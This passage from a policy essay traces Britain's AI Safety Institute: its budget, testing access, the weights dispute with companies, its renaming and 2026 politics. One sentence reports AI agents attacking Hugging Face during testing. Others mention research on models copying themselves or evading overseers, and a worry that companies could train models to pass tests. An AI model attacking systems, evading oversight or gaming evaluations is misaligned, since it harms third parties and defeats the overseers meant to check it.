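| Verdict on safety | Safe or not safe | It does not designate any system as "safe" |

The paper says that AISI "is not a regulator". It also says that testing might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities, so a clean result would only mean that the testers had found no danger. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, told TIME much the same thing a year later, adding that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could only take place inside the companies.

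The taskforce's budget alone would have ruled out building frontier models. Hogarth told TIME in 2023 that companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, and the whole taskforce had about $126 million. He thought Britain could still contribute to safety research because that research cost much less.

AISI has priority use of Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. At the training speeds assumed earlier, the whole machine would take a little over two days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which MAGIC would ban a training run. But leading companies passed that threshold years ago, and AISI shares the machine with other British researchers.

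By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release. The effect of this testing is harder to judge. TIME noted that, for security and intellectual property reasons, AISI often does not publish its results or reveal whether a company acted on them. The public might therefore not know if a company released a model with a serious flaw that AISI had found.

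### The dispute over model weights

Before anyone had settled the technical details, Sunak announced "early or priority access" to the companies' models. In the summer of 2023, according to TIME, British negotiators asked the companies for the models' weights. This was much closer to the access the Island would have had, and would have let the government study a model more deeply than it could by typing questions to it.

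The companies would not consider giving Britain their model weights. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. If Britain got the weights, other governments would ask for them too, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon decided that their tests would work through a chat interface and dropped the request. They privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

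AISI's staff still worried that if they ran tests on a company's computers, the company's staff could read the questions and train the model to give reassuring answers. The companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and AISI agreed that its staff would not enter classified information. The testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that could plan advanced experiments with one could do the same with the other.

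Clifford gave a different account, telling MPs on 8 November 2023 that the government had "not asked at this stage for full model weights" because it did not need them for these tests. TIME's account is probably right, although it relies partly on unnamed sources. Irving told the magazine on the record that AISI would "ask again, more intensely" if it later needed that access, which implies that somebody had asked before. Clifford may have meant only the agreements then under negotiation.

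He also told MPs that the government should test a model in the form the public would get, so a chatbot should be tested as a chatbot and a model with downloadable weights should be tested in full. This makes sense if the main danger is criminals misusing a released model. It makes less sense for a God-like system, which could do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

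The episode is also a bad sign for Hogarth's hope that the companies might turn themselves into something like CERN. That would require them to give up their weights, their staff and their main business. In 2023 three of them would not even share their weights with a friendly government whose leader they had just met. They had a good security reason for refusing, but any government setting up the Island would have had to override it.

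Even the access the companies did grant was not legally binding, and Clifford conceded that they could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow". Officials therefore had to stay on good terms with the companies, which was awkward because they might also have to tell one that its new product was dangerous.

### Retreat or preparation

AISI can look like a retreat from what Hogarth had argued for. He had objected to a few companies making decisions for all of humanity, and he now chairs an institute that helps those companies test their products. TIME mentions the view that AISI is "a taxpayer-funded helper" to firms that release potentially dangerous systems on their own authority. Hogarth had also described a window in 2023 for controlling new hardware, and he spent its last months working for a government that made no attempt to use it.

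This is a little unfair to Hogarth. The prime minister had asked him to hire researchers, not to write laws or control chips. When he arrived, the technology department had one person with a background in machine learning, who had left a doctorate to advise the minister. After 11 weeks, the taskforce had ten experienced researchers and an advisory board that included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

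People at AISI think governments need that expertise before they can influence AI at all. The Island's member states would also need their own experts to check whether a system was safe, because they could not rely entirely on the facility's scientists. AISI's staff would be obvious candidates to judge the release test, although they do not currently certify any model.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says that when he left DeepMind, he assumed most useful safety research had to happen inside a company. He now calls this "a bad take", because companies tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of approaches and independent researchers can try others. But he still thinks company researchers are best placed for work that requires training at full scale or complete access to the internals of the most advanced models. An inspector at the Island would need that kind of experience, and AISI's staff can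 get only some of it.

The case that AISI prepared for the Island is convincing with regard to its staff. But there is no sign that ministers ever planned to go further, so AISI was not a first step towards the Island. Hogarth's plan also depended on a worldwide ban, which is harder to achieve than hiring 100 experts, and AISI has no power to impose a ban on even one company in London.

Hogarth still argues for working across borders. He told TIME in 2025 that AI safety research was "a global public good" and that no company or country could manage it alone. His reason for wanting an intergovernmental facility was similar, but sister institutes can meet this need by sharing their findings, without a joint facility or any bans.

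### From safety to security

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that AISI would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute would get a team to study criminal misuse and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. "Security" here means protection from crime and threats to the state, which is broader than protecting a laboratory from thieves.

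Hogarth insisted that AISI had focused on security "from the start". Fortune (2025) noted that it had also worked on social problems such as biased systems and the manipulation of public opinion. Both accounts have some support. Hogarth told the Lords in 2023 that national security came first, but the founding paper also listed discrimination and effects on democracy among AISI's early priorities.

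After the change, AISI continued to study the dangers in Hogarth's essay. Its current research covers alignment, the control of models that may not be fully aligned, and whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade their overseers. It dropped its work on bias, which had little to do with the essay.

### Britain in 2026

AISI's reputation was high by the spring of 2026. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only organisation outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In June, President Trump imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. British users, including AISI, lost access for three weeks, according to *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* (Coleman and Lawrence).

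Before the export controls, AISI had mainly needed to stay on good terms with the companies. The controls showed that the US government could end AISI's access even when a company was willing to continue. For a country like Britain, this may be the best argument for something like the Island. A treaty could give members a right to see the most advanced systems, whereas AISI can see them only while an American company and the American president both allow it.

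Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, in his first week. AISI moved to a new office at the centre of government. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, and Clifford called the decision "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

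That same week Burnham set up a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic. Ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as their model. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) describes its aims as better public services, economic growth and wider use of AI. Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors, runs the taskforce. Its name is similar to that of Hogarth's 2023 taskforce, but its main purpose is to spread AI rather than contain it.

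If the United States and China ever agreed to slow down, each would need to know that the other was not secretly training new models. Coleman and Lawrence want the new taskforce to give AISI the additional role of leading work on technology to check this, which they compare to a speed camera. They propose it mainly to make Britain useful to both powers, but the work would also be AISI's first contribution to enforcing the kind of limits that Hogarth's ban requires. That would be a much more plausible route from AISI to the Island than turning AISI into a laboratory.

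Burnham showed little interest in AI when he took office. That changed at the end of November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI about the growing risks. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who thinks it took both to get him "truly exercised". This is better evidence of influence on a prime minister than anyone has produced for Hogarth's essay, although the letter's effect cannot be separated from the attack's.

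He told MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the compact: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. AISI will draft international standards for discussion and offer its expertise to other countries.

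Such an agreement would give AISI a more international role than it has ever had. But the guardrails do not ban private companies from building superintelligence, or include a plan for a public laboratory to build it instead.
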